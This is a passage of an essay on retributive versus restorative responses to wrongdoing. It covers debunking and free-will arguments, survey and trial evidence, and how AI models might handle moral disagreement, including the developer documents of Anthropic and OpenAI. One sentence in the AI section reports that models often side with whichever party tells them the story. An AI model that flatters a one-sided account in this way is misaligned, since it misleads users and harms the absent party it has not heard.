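Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, objects that arguments like Greene's also undermine beliefs that their supporters need. Animals that avoided pain survived longer, so evolution can explain why people think pain is bad without assuming that it really is. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, it should also discredit the belief that pain is bad. But anyone who wants to replace retribution with whatever reduces suffering has to believe that suffering is bad.

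A critic of retribution might answer that concern for everyone's suffering goes beyond what evolution gave us, since it favoured concern for relatives and allies. Kahane replies with the example of a man who feels driven to count the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his own grass isn't special, so he should count all the grass in the world. Counting more grass doesn't make the activity any less pointless, and Kahane's argument is that extending our concern to everyone likewise doesn't justify it if evolution has already undermined its basis.

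Kahane also points out that the argument assumes moral truths are independent of human attitudes. If what people deserve ultimately depends on what people care about, there is no separate truth that evolution could have led us away from. Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief lacks support, not that it is false.

In *The Evolution of Retribution*, Wiegman (2017) tries to defend a narrower version of the argument. He argues that anger makes people feel that punishment has value apart from its consequences, but that this feeling evolved because acting on it had good consequences. In one experiment by Fehr and Gächter, players each had 20 units of money and could put some into a shared project. When they could pay to punish people who gave too little, average contributions immediately rose above 12 units, whereas without punishment most people eventually gave nothing.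 A feeling that evolved because of benefits like these can't indicate that punishment has value apart from its consequences. The belief that pain is bad escapes this version of the argument because it isn't about the value of an action apart from its consequences.

Wiegman imagines a Geppetto who builds a scrawny artificial boy and gives him an urge to resist bullies. Geppetto knows that the bullies will eventually pick on someone easier, but the boy can't always see that far ahead and just feels that he should fight back. Once he learns why he has the urge, he shouldn't treat it as evidence that fighting back is valuable in itself, though he may still be wise to act on it. Similarly, a society could stop believing that offenders' suffering is good in itself and still give them roughly what they seem to deserve, because doing so works.

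Wiegman's argument is more convincing than Greene's because Wiegman claims less. The argument leaves the general worry about evolution and morality unresolved, and it depends on an evolutionary explanation that is plausible but unproven.

Forgiveness has an evolutionary explanation too. Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak argued in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013) that revenge evolved to deter people from harming us, and forgiveness to preserve relationships that were still worth having. Petersen and colleagues similarly explain why people prefer repair with someone they will need again. But being useful doesn't make an offender more worthy of forgiveness. We therefore can't prefer forgiveness to punishment just because the wish to punish evolved.

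Repair holds up better than retribution against Wiegman's version of the argument, which doesn't apply to someone who favours a meeting for its results, such as helping the co-worker recover and get the rent money back. The argument still applies to anyone who feels that forgiving is good regardless of its results.

### If nobody is ultimately responsible

Another argument against desert applies wherever our feelings come from. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen, in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004), imagine scientists who design a man to become a criminal by choosing his genes and controlling his upbringing. It seems unfair to say that he deserves to suffer, since the scientists made him what he is. Nobody else chooses their genes or childhood either, so Greene and Cohen ask why it should matter that no scientist planned ours. They expect neuroscience to make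 the causes of behaviour more vivid and so weaken support for retribution. The case for deterring crime and containing dangerous people would remain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* lists Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso among recent philosophers who doubt that people are morally responsible. For those who are undecided, Caruso argues that deliberately harming someone requires a strong justification, and that it is too uncertain whether people have the kind of free will that would make them deserve it. He would treat dangerous offenders somewhat like carriers of a serious disease. The state could confine them to protect others but would have no reason to make them suffer, and it would put more effort into preventing crime.

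Many philosophers reply that people can be responsible without having created their own characters, as long as they can understand reasons and act on them. The cashier could do this, but someone having a seizure couldn't. *Re: Morse and Retribution*, a critical commentary, reports that the law professor Stephen Morse defended retribution at a 2005 conference. Morse argued that neuroscience had revealed nothing about people that should make us rethink responsibility or the reasons for punishment.

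This reply explains why courts excuse some people and not others, but it doesn't show that the people they don't excuse deserve to suffer. The cashier could be fully responsible for the theft, and owe the co-worker an apology and 400 pounds, without deserving to suffer.

Caruso's proposal lets the state confine people because they are dangerous, so it could allow the state to confine someone who hasn't done anything wrong yet. Caruso needs another principle to prevent this, such as a rule that the state must restrict people's freedom as little as safety allows. A retributivist can simply say that the person doesn't deserve it. Even people who doubt that suffering is ever good in itself may want to keep desert as a limit.

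### Is an offender's suffering enough?

Because Moore relies on judgments that he thinks most people share, Bauer and Poama could test his claims with a survey. They described a man sentenced to ten years in prison for rape. A head injury meant that he would almost certainly never rape anyone again, and his sentence wouldn't deter anyone else. Participants read different versions of the case. In prison, the man was happy, unhappy, or neither, and he either made no attempt at amends or wrote apologies to the victim and asked to work for an organisation that helps victims of sexual abuse. The table shows how far 881 people thought justice had been done, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (fully).

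| In prison he felt | No attempt at amends | Apologies and offer of work |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 4.93 | 6.27 |
| Neither | 5.43 | 6.49 |
| Unhappy | 5.61 | 6.72 |

A prisoner's attempt to make amends raised the rating by 1.17 points on average. Each step in the prisoner's mood from happy to neutral to unhappy raised it by only 0.28. People therefore gave some weight to suffering, but they thought a happy prisoner who tried to make amends came closer to justice than an unhappy one who didn't.

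Bauer and Poama acknowledge that the amends took up more of the text, which may have exaggerated their effect. The man also spent ten years in prison in every version, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have accepted an apology in place of prison. A retributivist could say that those ten years are a deserved penalty even if the prisoner is cheerful.

Survey respondents also described the most important aim of punishment in their own words. About 35% mentioned deterrence, 32% rehabilitation and 23% making offenders aware of what they had done, but only 12% mentioned suffering. Yet when asked whether criminals deserve to suffer even if it benefits nobody, 70% chose a number in the upper half of the scale. Someone can believe that criminals deserve to suffer and still have a more important reason to punish them. The answers count against Moore's claim that people consider deserved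 suffering a sufficient reason to punish, although the aims people state often don't match the sentences they choose.

### Do people disobey laws they think unjust?

Lawmakers might have a practical reason to follow retributive intuitions even if those intuitions can't reveal what anyone deserves. Paul Robinson, who calls this theory empirical desert, argues that people obey the law partly because they trust its moral judgment. When courts punish much more or less than ordinary people think right, the law loses credibility, and people become less willing to follow it or to cooperate as witnesses and jurors. Robinson concludes that a system based on shared views of desert may prevent more crime than one designed to deter or incapacitate offenders.

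In *Putting Desert in Its Place*, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) tested this theory in seven studies. As in Robinson's own research, participants largely agreed about which crimes were worse, but they agreed much less about the right punishments. This is a serious problem for the theory because if half the public wants a robber to get two years and the other half wants ten, any sentence will seem unjust to many people.

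Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein also found little evidence that people became significantly more willing to break the law when it departed from their views on punishment, especially once some time had passed. Any effect they found was about as strong when the law didn't reflect people's wish to prevent crime as when it didn't reflect their views on what offenders deserve. Participants would accept a departure from the deserved sentence if they thought it would prevent crime in some other way, except for the most serious offences.

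These results weaken Robinson's case without refuting it. People who say they would still obey the law may not do so. Reading about an unpopular sentence probably damages someone's respect for the law less than years of dealing with courts they distrust.

Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein use the example of Joe, an armed robber, to contrast retribution with prevention. If a murderer deserves twelve years and a burglar two, a retributivist might give Joe seven. Someone who cares only about prevention might hold Joe longer if he is a career criminal, or release him early if he is a first offender who regrets what he did. A compromise would use what Joe deserves to set a range, perhaps five to nine years, and his risk of reoffending to decide when he is released within it. A judge could accept this compromise without believing that Joe's suffering is good in itself.

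### The case for repair

Supporters of restorative justice disagree about whether they offer a better kind of justice or something other than justice. The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie argued in the 1970s that the state takes conflicts away from the people they belong to. Johnstone, in *Towards a 'Justice Agenda' for Restorative Justice*, explains that Christie later objected even to the word "justice" in the movement's name, because it reminds people of courts that exist to inflict pain. For Christie, a meeting should help both sides understand each other and find a solution they can accept, without having to claim that it is just.

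Howard Zehr, one of the restorative justice movement's best-known thinkers, believes that repair is a form of justice. In Zehr's account, the idea that justice means punishment came to dominate the West only in the last few centuries, and older traditions put more emphasis on making things right between people. The historical evidence for this is mixed, since many families accepted payment for a killing only because the alternative was a feud. Desmond Tutu also appealed to restorative justice when critics complained that South Africa had let the perpetrators of atrocities go unpunished. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite also considers restoration part of justice, but keeps punishment as a last resort.

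Johnstone notes that showing restorative justice is another kind of justice doesn't show that it is better. He suggests asking whether punishment is enough for justice, even if it is necessary. The philosopher Thomas Talbott argues that wrongdoers could fully satisfy justice only by undoing all the harm they caused. Few can do this after a serious crime, so punishment meets only some of justice's demands.

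This is the strongest argument for repair because a retributivist can accept it. Even if the cashier fully deserves a suspension, it still leaves the co-worker 400 pounds short. Roberts (2023), in *Theorizing a Restorative Response to Homicide*, makes a similar case about murder, where the person most wronged can't attend a meeting. Roberts would allow prison sentences but design them to encourage remorse and apology, and to help the families and friends of both victim and offender. Roberts would abolish execution because it is incompatible with these aims.

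### What repair can leave out

Robinson supports restorative meetings but thinks they should accompany punishment, not replace it. In a 2003 essay, he accused the movement's leaders of pursuing an "anti-justice agenda" by trying to abolish deserved punishment. A possible reply comes from the Belgian criminologist Lode Walgrave, who suggests that offenders can answer for a crime by actively repairing the damage instead of passively undergoing pain. This works better for a thief who can return the money than for a murderer.

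The philosopher Antony Duff has a different objection. He argues that some wrongs concern the whole community, so the community should condemn them publicly and not leave them to the people directly involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* explains that this censure distinguishes punishment from a penalty such as a parking ticket. If the cashier and the co-worker privately agree on repayment, nobody has told the rest of the staff that the theft was wrong.

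Censure doesn't obviously require a burden, since the manager could condemn the theft in front of everyone without stopping the cashier's pay. Duff answers that words are easy to ignore, whereas a burden makes offenders focus on what they did and lets them express a serious apology. He therefore sees punishment as a way to restore relationships. Gade, in *A Consequentialist, Democratic, and Evidence-Based Approach to Crime Management*, similarly proposes regarding restorative justice as a constructive form of punishment. Many supporters of restorative justice would reject that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Christie and Zehr among abolitionists, who argue that legal punishment can't be justified even in principle.

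Meetings can also pressure victims. An offender may apologise only to get a lighter sentence, and a victim may feel obliged to forgive. Rossner (2017), in *Restorative justice and victims of crime*, describes Braithwaite's safeguards against this. Organisers must stop anyone from dominating the meeting and make sure everyone is heard respectfully. They may encourage participants to restore property or a sense of safety, but they shouldn't press anyone for remorse or forgiveness. Rossner also cites evidence that some victims don't want the burden of making decisions about the offender, so even a well-run meeting could be too much for them.

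Offenders may be treated unequally as well. Suppose two cashiers each steal 400 pounds. One victim is content with an apology and repayment, but the other also wants the cashier to do six weekends of unpaid work. A retributivist would call it unfair that two equally guilty people bear different burdens because of whom they stole from. A supporter of restorative justice could reply that the victims may need different things, and that identical sentences wouldn't reflect this. The United Nations principles rule out extreme demands but not smaller differences like this one.

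### What restorative programmes achieve

Governments have funded restorative justice both to reduce reoffending and to help victims. Rossner reports that the British Home Office paid for a large research project on reoffending in 2001. When the Ministry of Justice announced £29 million for restorative justice in 2013, it presented the money as support for victims.

The best-known systematic review of the evidence is by Heather Strang, Lawrence Sherman and colleagues (2013) for the Campbell Collaboration. They combined ten randomised trials of face-to-face conferences, involving 1,879 offenders. Over two years, offenders assigned to a conference reoffended less often, by an average of 0.155 standard deviations. This is a small effect, meaning roughly that a typical offender in the conference group did better than 56% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if conferences had no effect.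 Even so, in seven British trials the savings from prevented crime were about four to eight times the cost of the conferences.

The offenders and victims had agreed to meet before the researchers assigned them to a group. Both groups therefore contained willing people, which makes the comparison fair, but we can't assume that conferences would work for people who refuse. In many of the trials, the conference was in addition to ordinary prosecution or punishment, so those trials show that repair can add something to punishment but not that it can replace it.

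The Make-it-Right programme in San Francisco replaced prosecution with restorative justice conferencing. Yotam Shem-Tov, Steven Raphael and Alissa Skog (2024), in *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?*, studied 143 people aged 13 to 17 who faced felony charges of medium severity, such as burglary or assault. They were randomly assigned either to a group that could join the programme or to the usual prosecution. Assignment to the programme reduced the chance of another arrest within six months by 19 percentage points, or 44%, which implies a fall from about 43% to 24%. The difference was still there four years later.

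Shem-Tov and colleagues compared everyone assigned to the programme with everyone assigned to prosecution, so the result can't come from counting only the most motivated participants. But the study was small, and the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller. Participants avoided prosecution only if they completed the programme, so some of the improvement could come from the threat of prosecution, or from staying out of the courts, rather than from meeting the victim.

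Reviews of larger sets of studies show less impressive results. A 2017 review by David Wilson, Ajima Olaghere and Catherine Kimbrell found that restorative programmes for young offenders generally seemed to reduce offending. The effects were smaller in randomised trials than in weaker studies, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit came from differences between those who took part and those who didn't. A later meta-analysis by Lindsay Fulham and colleagues also found a small average reduction in reoffending.

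The results for victims are more consistent. In the Campbell review, victims assigned to a conference were more satisfied with how their cases were handled than victims assigned to the normal process. Rossner cites research in which victims wanted information, respect, a chance to speak, and material and emotional repair. Victims who could speak in court didn't typically demand harsh sentences.

Satisfaction doesn't prove that an outcome is just, though, since a victim could be satisfied with an agreement that asks far too much of the offender. According to the theory of procedural justice that Rossner describes, people judge an official process by how it treats them, whatever the outcome. Courts might therefore satisfy more victims just by keeping them informed and listening to them. The victims in these trials had also agreed to a meeting, so we can learn little from their satisfaction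 about victims who would never want to meet the offender.

### What facts can and cannot settle

Better trials could show whether conferences prevent reoffending, which victims benefit, and whether people break the law when sentences offend their sense of what offenders deserve. The answers would matter most to people who justify punishment by its results, since they should prefer any alternative that prevents as much crime at lower cost. Prisons in 40 American states cost taxpayers $39 billion, according to a 2012 study that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, so even a modest improvement could be worthwhile.

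Moore has less reason to care about these results, because he would punish an offender even if it prevented nothing. Christie could likewise support meetings that had no effect on reoffending, because he wanted people to understand each other. Neither is ignoring the evidence, since they disagree about the purpose of responding to a crime, which experimental trials can't settle.

The debunking and free will arguments combine facts with philosophical assumptions. Psychologists can investigate whether anger drives retributive judgments, and biologists can ask how anger evolved, but they can't discover whether moral truths depend on human attitudes, or whether someone who understands reasons and acts on them can deserve to suffer. Researchers could also measure how much restorative agreements vary between similar offenders, but people would still have to decide how much variation is acceptable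 in return for giving victims a say.

Even if the shop's manager knew for certain that a meeting and a two-week suspension were equally good at preventing another theft, the manager would still have to decide whether the cashier deserved to lose two weeks' pay.

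## Whose intuitions should a model follow when people disagree?

People who know all the facts about a theft can still disagree about what the thief deserves. When a manager decides, the staff at least know whom to complain to. A language model may advise thousands of people about similar thefts in places with opposite views of the right response, so its developer has to decide which views it should follow.

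Suppose the shop has branches in two towns. The northern town has 60,000 adults, and 70% of them think a cashier who steals 400 pounds should be dismissed and prosecuted. The southern town has 40,000 adults, and 25% of them think so. Everyone else prefers an agreement to repay the money. The table shows what a model would recommend under five policies.

| Policy | Northern town | Southern town |
|---|---|---|
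| Follow the overall majority | Dismissal and prosecution | Dismissal and prosecution |
| Follow the local community or law | Dismissal and prosecution | Agreed repayment |
| Present the range of reasonable views | Both, with reasons | Both, with reasons |
| Apply principles from a fair process | Whatever the principles imply | Whatever the principles imply |
| Reach its own view | Whatever the model concludes | Whatever the model concludes |

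The best policy depends mostly on the model's role. A model that advises one person has different duties from one that helps a judge, and it usually has much less information.

### Counting everyone's vote

Across both towns, 52,000 of the 100,000 adults want dismissal and prosecution, so a model that follows the majority recommends them in each town. This approach counts everyone equally. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that voting can make principles legitimate because people have actively endorsed them.

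But three quarters of the southern town would reject the result, and the total hides their view, as happened when a reward model pooled two groups of raters. A majority can also be unjust. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that a population might strongly support a discriminatory policy. Prosecuting only cashiers from an unpopular minority would be unfair even if most people wanted it.

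A vote also gives a stranger as much say as the co-worker who can't pay the rent. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. On that view, the co-worker's claim to the 400 pounds should count for more than a stranger's wish to make an example of the cashier.

Sometimes there is no majority view to follow. Suppose a third of people rank prosecution first, suspension second and repayment last, and another third rank suspension first, repayment second and prosecution last. The rest put repayment first but prefer prosecution to suspension, because they think the two people involved can't keep working together unless they have made up. Two thirds then prefer prosecution to suspension, two thirds suspension to repayment, and two thirds repayment to prosecution. Whatever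 the model recommends, most people would prefer a particular alternative. Gabriel cites results of this kind, which go back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, as an obstacle to combining people's views by formula.

A defender of majority rule can reply that people should discuss and vote on general rules rather than on each cashier. A rule against prosecuting first-time thieves who repay the money protects popular and unpopular cashiers alike. Voting on general rules makes it harder to single people out, but it doesn't help the southern town, which could lose that vote too.

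### Local custom and local law

If the model follows the majority in each town, 28,000 people disagree with their town's recommendation, compared with 48,000 if it follows the overall vote. Gabriel finds it appealing to align AI with the principles of justice that a society endorses, but sees limits to this approach. Some societies widely support oppressive practices. Groups with decent but different principles still come into conflict, and it may be impractical to split a global technology into local versions.

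Oppressive practices are the most serious problem for a model judging wrongdoing. Neighbours might blame the co-worker for keeping cash in a locker and embarrassing the shop with a complaint, or they might expect the co-worker's brothers to beat the cashier. A model that simply followed local opinion would tell the co-worker to keep quiet in the first case and help plan the beating in the second.

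One reply is to follow local norms only within the limits of human rights. Gabriel notes that people have defended these rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, and that most people agree that individuals deserve some protection from violence. That rules out the beating. But Gabriel acknowledges that human rights doctrine mainly concerns how states treat individuals, so it less clearly rules out shaming the victim. A developer would need to add a rule against blaming people for wrongs that others did to them.

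A model can also describe a norm without adopting it. The co-worker may need to know that the neighbours will take the cashier's side, and the cashier may need to know that the northern branch always calls the police.

Where local law gives an answer, it is a better guide than local opinion, because laws are public and a model that guesses local opinion from the user's language will often be wrong. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, describes how law handles disagreement. A democratic authority makes general rules, and their practical meaning becomes clearer as people apply them to cases. People can then agree on what a rule requires even if they disagree about the values behind it. But the law often leaves the hardest decision open. Although theft is a crime in both towns, the manager may still be free to dismiss the cashier, suspend them or accept repayment.

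### Setting out the range of views

A model could avoid choosing between the towns by presenting both opinions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. A steerably pluralistic model can answer from a chosen perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

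Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting survey results but poor for recommending penalties, because the model would recommend prosecution to a random 52 of every 100 managers. Steerable pluralism doesn't specify who chooses the view the model follows, and a cashier in the north would have good reason to choose the southern view.

Critics can call it evasive to present the whole range of views, though doing so seems safer. The manager has to act soon and already knows that people disagree. Neuman warns that models may settle on "safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must yield", and that a single moderate answer can hide a split between incompatible views. Presenting the range also requires judgment, because someone has to decide that prosecution and repayment are reasonable responses and the beating isn't.

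A model that surveys people's views can answer much of this criticism by being specific about where they agree and disagree. People in both towns agree that the theft was wrong and that the co-worker should get the 400 pounds back, so the model can state both firmly. It can then explain that they disagree about whether the cashier should also lose a job and get a criminal record, and say which facts might matter to each side, such as whether the cashier has stolen before. If the manager still wants a recommendation, the model can give one and say which disputed value it depends on. The criticism still applies to a model that treats everything as equally contested, including whether stealing rent money is wrong.

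### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel argues that developers should look for fair principles rather than the true moral theory. Even someone who had found the true theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone by evidence and reasoning alone, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel and Keeling develop this argument in *A Matter of Principle* (2025). They object that aiming for an AI that is helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance when several people are involved, and neglects the need to justify the system's actions to the people they affect. By that standard, a model that advises the cashier should be able to justify its advice to the co-worker as well.

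The political philosopher John Rawls proposed a test of fairness in which people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. In the version Gabriel describes, they don't know their own moral beliefs either.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler version in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, analysing the answers of 2,101 people across five online experiments. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three bots, and in most of the experiments participants believed the bots were people. Some positions in the group were much more productive than others. An AI assistant could either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible by helping those already doing best. Some participants chose the assistant's rule before learning their position, and others chose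 afterwards.

In four of the five experiments, the odds of choosing the rule that helped the worst-off were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high for people behind the veil as for people who knew their position. If half of the people who knew their position had chosen that rule, between 69% and 90% of those behind the veil would have chosen it.

Choices made behind the veil also tended to last. Participants then moved to a new position, where some would lose out under the rule that had just helped them. In the second experiment, among those who would lose out, 66% of people who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that rule, compared with 30% of those who had made the same choice knowing their position. In the first experiment, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2%.

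Only the fifth experiment found no detectable effect of the veil. In that experiment, the researchers called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words. The sample was small, but the first experiment was about the same size and found the largest effect, so part of the veil's effect in the other experiments may depend on a label that mentions "the most disadvantaged".

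This result is hard to apply to the cashier. Chance put the disadvantaged players in their position, but the cashier chose to steal, and a retributivist would deny that a thief facing a penalty has the same claim to help. It is also unclear who is worst off. The co-worker, who can't pay the rent, is worst off before anyone responds to the theft, but the cashier may be after a prosecution.

More importantly, the experiment hid people's positions but not their beliefs, so it tested a remedy for self-interest, while the two towns disagree about values. Someone in the northern town who doesn't know whether they will be the thief or the victim can still believe that thieves deserve prosecution. A veil might work better on a shop's owners writing a theft policy that only their employees will face. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) reports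 that the researchers said the method needs testing with other uses of AI and in more cultures.

Even with a fair process, people may also agree only on something vague. Both towns might vote for "a proportionate response that puts the victim first", and each would interpret it as its own preferred response. Caputo proposes using AI to generate cases that give such rules a definite meaning. The towns could vote on twenty thefts that differ in amount, motive and whether the thief has repaid the money. They would probably still disagree about some of the thefts, but a developer would know which ones.

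### Letting the model reach its own view

A language model has no property to steal, and it has learned from text by people in very different positions. Neuman suggests that it might therefore approach impartiality by combining many standpoints, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere", whereas Rawls tried to remove them.

Neuman also gives less flattering explanations for an answer that sounds impartial. The model may be averaging the opinions in its training data, repeating the norms of educated, English-speaking institutions, or using the language of fairness that its later training rewarded. To tell these apart, Neuman would test models on societies of invented groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, so that familiar labels couldn't trigger a familiar political answer. Researchers could also swap the groups' identities while keeping their circumstances the same to see whether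 the judgment changed.

The paper reports none of the data comparing people with models that its abstract mentions, so the view from everywhere is still only a hypothesis. There is also evidence against it, since models often side with whichever party tells them the story, which an impartial judge wouldn't do.

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios, found that models favour some moral theories, including Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty, over others. Kant's theory supports retribution, while Bentham's justifies punishment only by its benefits. A model that leans towards both could recommend either response to the cashier, depending on which theory the question leads it to apply.

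The best argument for letting a model reason for itself is that everybody else may be wrong. Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and that tying AI too closely to present-day morality would be a mistake. But a model that corrects a majority's mistakes can also make its own and spread them across millions of conversations. Neuman concludes that models should advise, and that a model's recommendation alone doesn't make a decision legitimate.

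A developer can train a model to reason well without dictating its conclusion. Philosophers and other ethics experts wrote *MOREBENCH*'s scoring criteria, such as whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55), so the criteria seem to measure the quality of reasoning rather than which side it supports. But more than 80% of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and experts elsewhere might look for different considerations.

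### Four jobs with different duties

Gabriel expects that people would choose different principles for different forms of AI, just as they hold individuals, companies and states to different standards. People would also choose different principles for the different jobs a model might do after the theft.

If the cashier asks for advice, the model works for the cashier, within limits. It should say what is likely to happen locally, because the risks vary from place to place. In the northern town, a written apology could become evidence in a prosecution, so the cashier may need legal advice before sending one. The model can also give its own opinion if the cashier wants it, since the cashier is free to ignore it. But it shouldn't help hide the theft, because the co-worker still has a claim to the money.

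A mediator works for both people, and the agreement is theirs, so its own opinion about the right penalty matters much less, as does the town's. A cashier and co-worker in the north may settle on repayment even though most of their neighbours would prosecute, provided that the law and their employer allow it. The mediator can be neutral between the two people and still be honest about the facts. Once the cashier has admitted the theft, the mediator shouldn't describe it as a misunderstanding. It should also stop the process if the co-worker seems to be giving up the money out of fear.

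Suppose the co-worker posts the cashier's photograph online with the word "thief", and somebody reports it. An AI content moderator has to decide whether the post breaks the platform's rules, not what the cashier deserves. It can see the post and perhaps the replies, but it cannot investigate the theft. If it followed local opinion, it might let people in the north shame the cashier while removing identical posts in the south. It should apply the platform's published rules in both towns, except where the law differs. Removing the post also penalises the co-worker, who should get a reason and a chance to appeal.

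A judge's assistant usually has the best evidence, because both sides can present their case and challenge the other's, but it should have the least freedom to act on its own view. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI in important public institutions must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights. The assistant can summarise the arguments, find sentences from similar cases and point out where the law leaves the judge a choice. It shouldn't let its own view of what the offender deserves influence a recommended number of months, because the judge has to answer for the sentence and might start from that number without knowing what went into it.

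### When a model hears only one side

An adviser usually knows only what one party says. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how little a convincing story may add.

Suppose 70% of complaints about workplace theft are right about the essential facts. In the other 30%, there is some crucial detail that the complainant has left out or got wrong, such as an earlier agreement that the cashier could borrow the money. If 95% of the accurate complainants describe a clear theft, and so do 80% of the inaccurate ones, then a description of a clear theft raises the chance that the complaint is accurate from 70% to only 73%:

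(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.73

The cashier's reply is much more informative. If cashiers admit the theft in 60% of cases where the co-worker is right and 5% of cases where the co-worker is wrong, an admission raises the chance that the co-worker is right to 97%, while a denial lowers it to 54%. More detail from the co-worker can't replace that reply if honest and mistaken people tell similar stories.

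A model that has only the co-worker's account should therefore make its blame conditional. It can respond that if the cashier took the money without permission, the cashier did wrong and owes it back. This is still a definite moral judgment, and the co-worker can see which facts it depends on. The model doesn't need to accuse the co-worker of lying or refuse to help.

A model should be even more careful about penalties. Intention, excuses and past behaviour affect what someone deserves, and an opponent is most likely to leave these details out. If new facts emerge, a dismissal is harder to undo than a mistaken opinion about the cashier. The model should suggest steps that are useful whoever is right, such as asking the manager to save the camera footage and hear the cashier's account before deciding anything. Even a demand for repayment assumes guilt, so the co-worker should ask for an explanation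 first.

If the cashier is the user instead and admits the theft, the model can be fairly sure it happened, because people seldom confess to thefts they didn't commit. It has much less reason to trust the cashier's excuses, or the claim that the co-worker hardly noticed the loss. It can still recommend an apology and repayment with some confidence, because the cashier, who would bear that burden, has given an account and can refuse the advice. But any burden it recommends for the co-worker, such as forgiving the cashier or waiting a year for the money, would fall on someone it hasn't heard from.

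### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Developers have taken positions on some of these questions in documents that guide their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It uses "good values" to mean "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values".

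This is close to letting the model reach its own view, although Askell and colleagues limit it. They want Claude to prioritise safety during the current period of AI development, which includes not undermining "appropriately sanctioned humans acting as a check on AI". They also note that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and they favour rules where mistakes would be especially serious. By that reasoning, a model that assists a judge should have stricter rules than one that discusses a user's quarrel with a friend.

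The constitution also distinguishes the people Claude acts for from others whose interests it should consider. Claude should respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". The cashier can decide whether to apologise, but can't decide alone whether the co-worker gets the money back.

OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to understand human values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Spec's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue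 what matters to them".

Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. These values could conflict in the cashier's case. The cashier may care most about keeping the job, while care for those affected would include the co-worker's rent, and the norms differ between the two towns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples because several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A more useful example would be a theft in which loyalty to the user, the victim's interests and local custom each support a different answer.

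On accountability, OpenAI says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Anthropic likewise calls its constitution the "final authority on our vision for Claude", a phrase still in its website's version in late November 2026. Neither arrangement gives the co-worker a say when the cashier is the user.

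The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that written constitutions, human feedback and crowdsourcing all fail to justify a model's answers or make them politically legitimate where people reasonably disagree, according to MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. A developer can reply that a published document at least lets outsiders object to its principles and check whether the models follow them. But publishing principles doesn't mean that people have consented to them, and models may not follow them fully. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its constitution, and OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect its new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.
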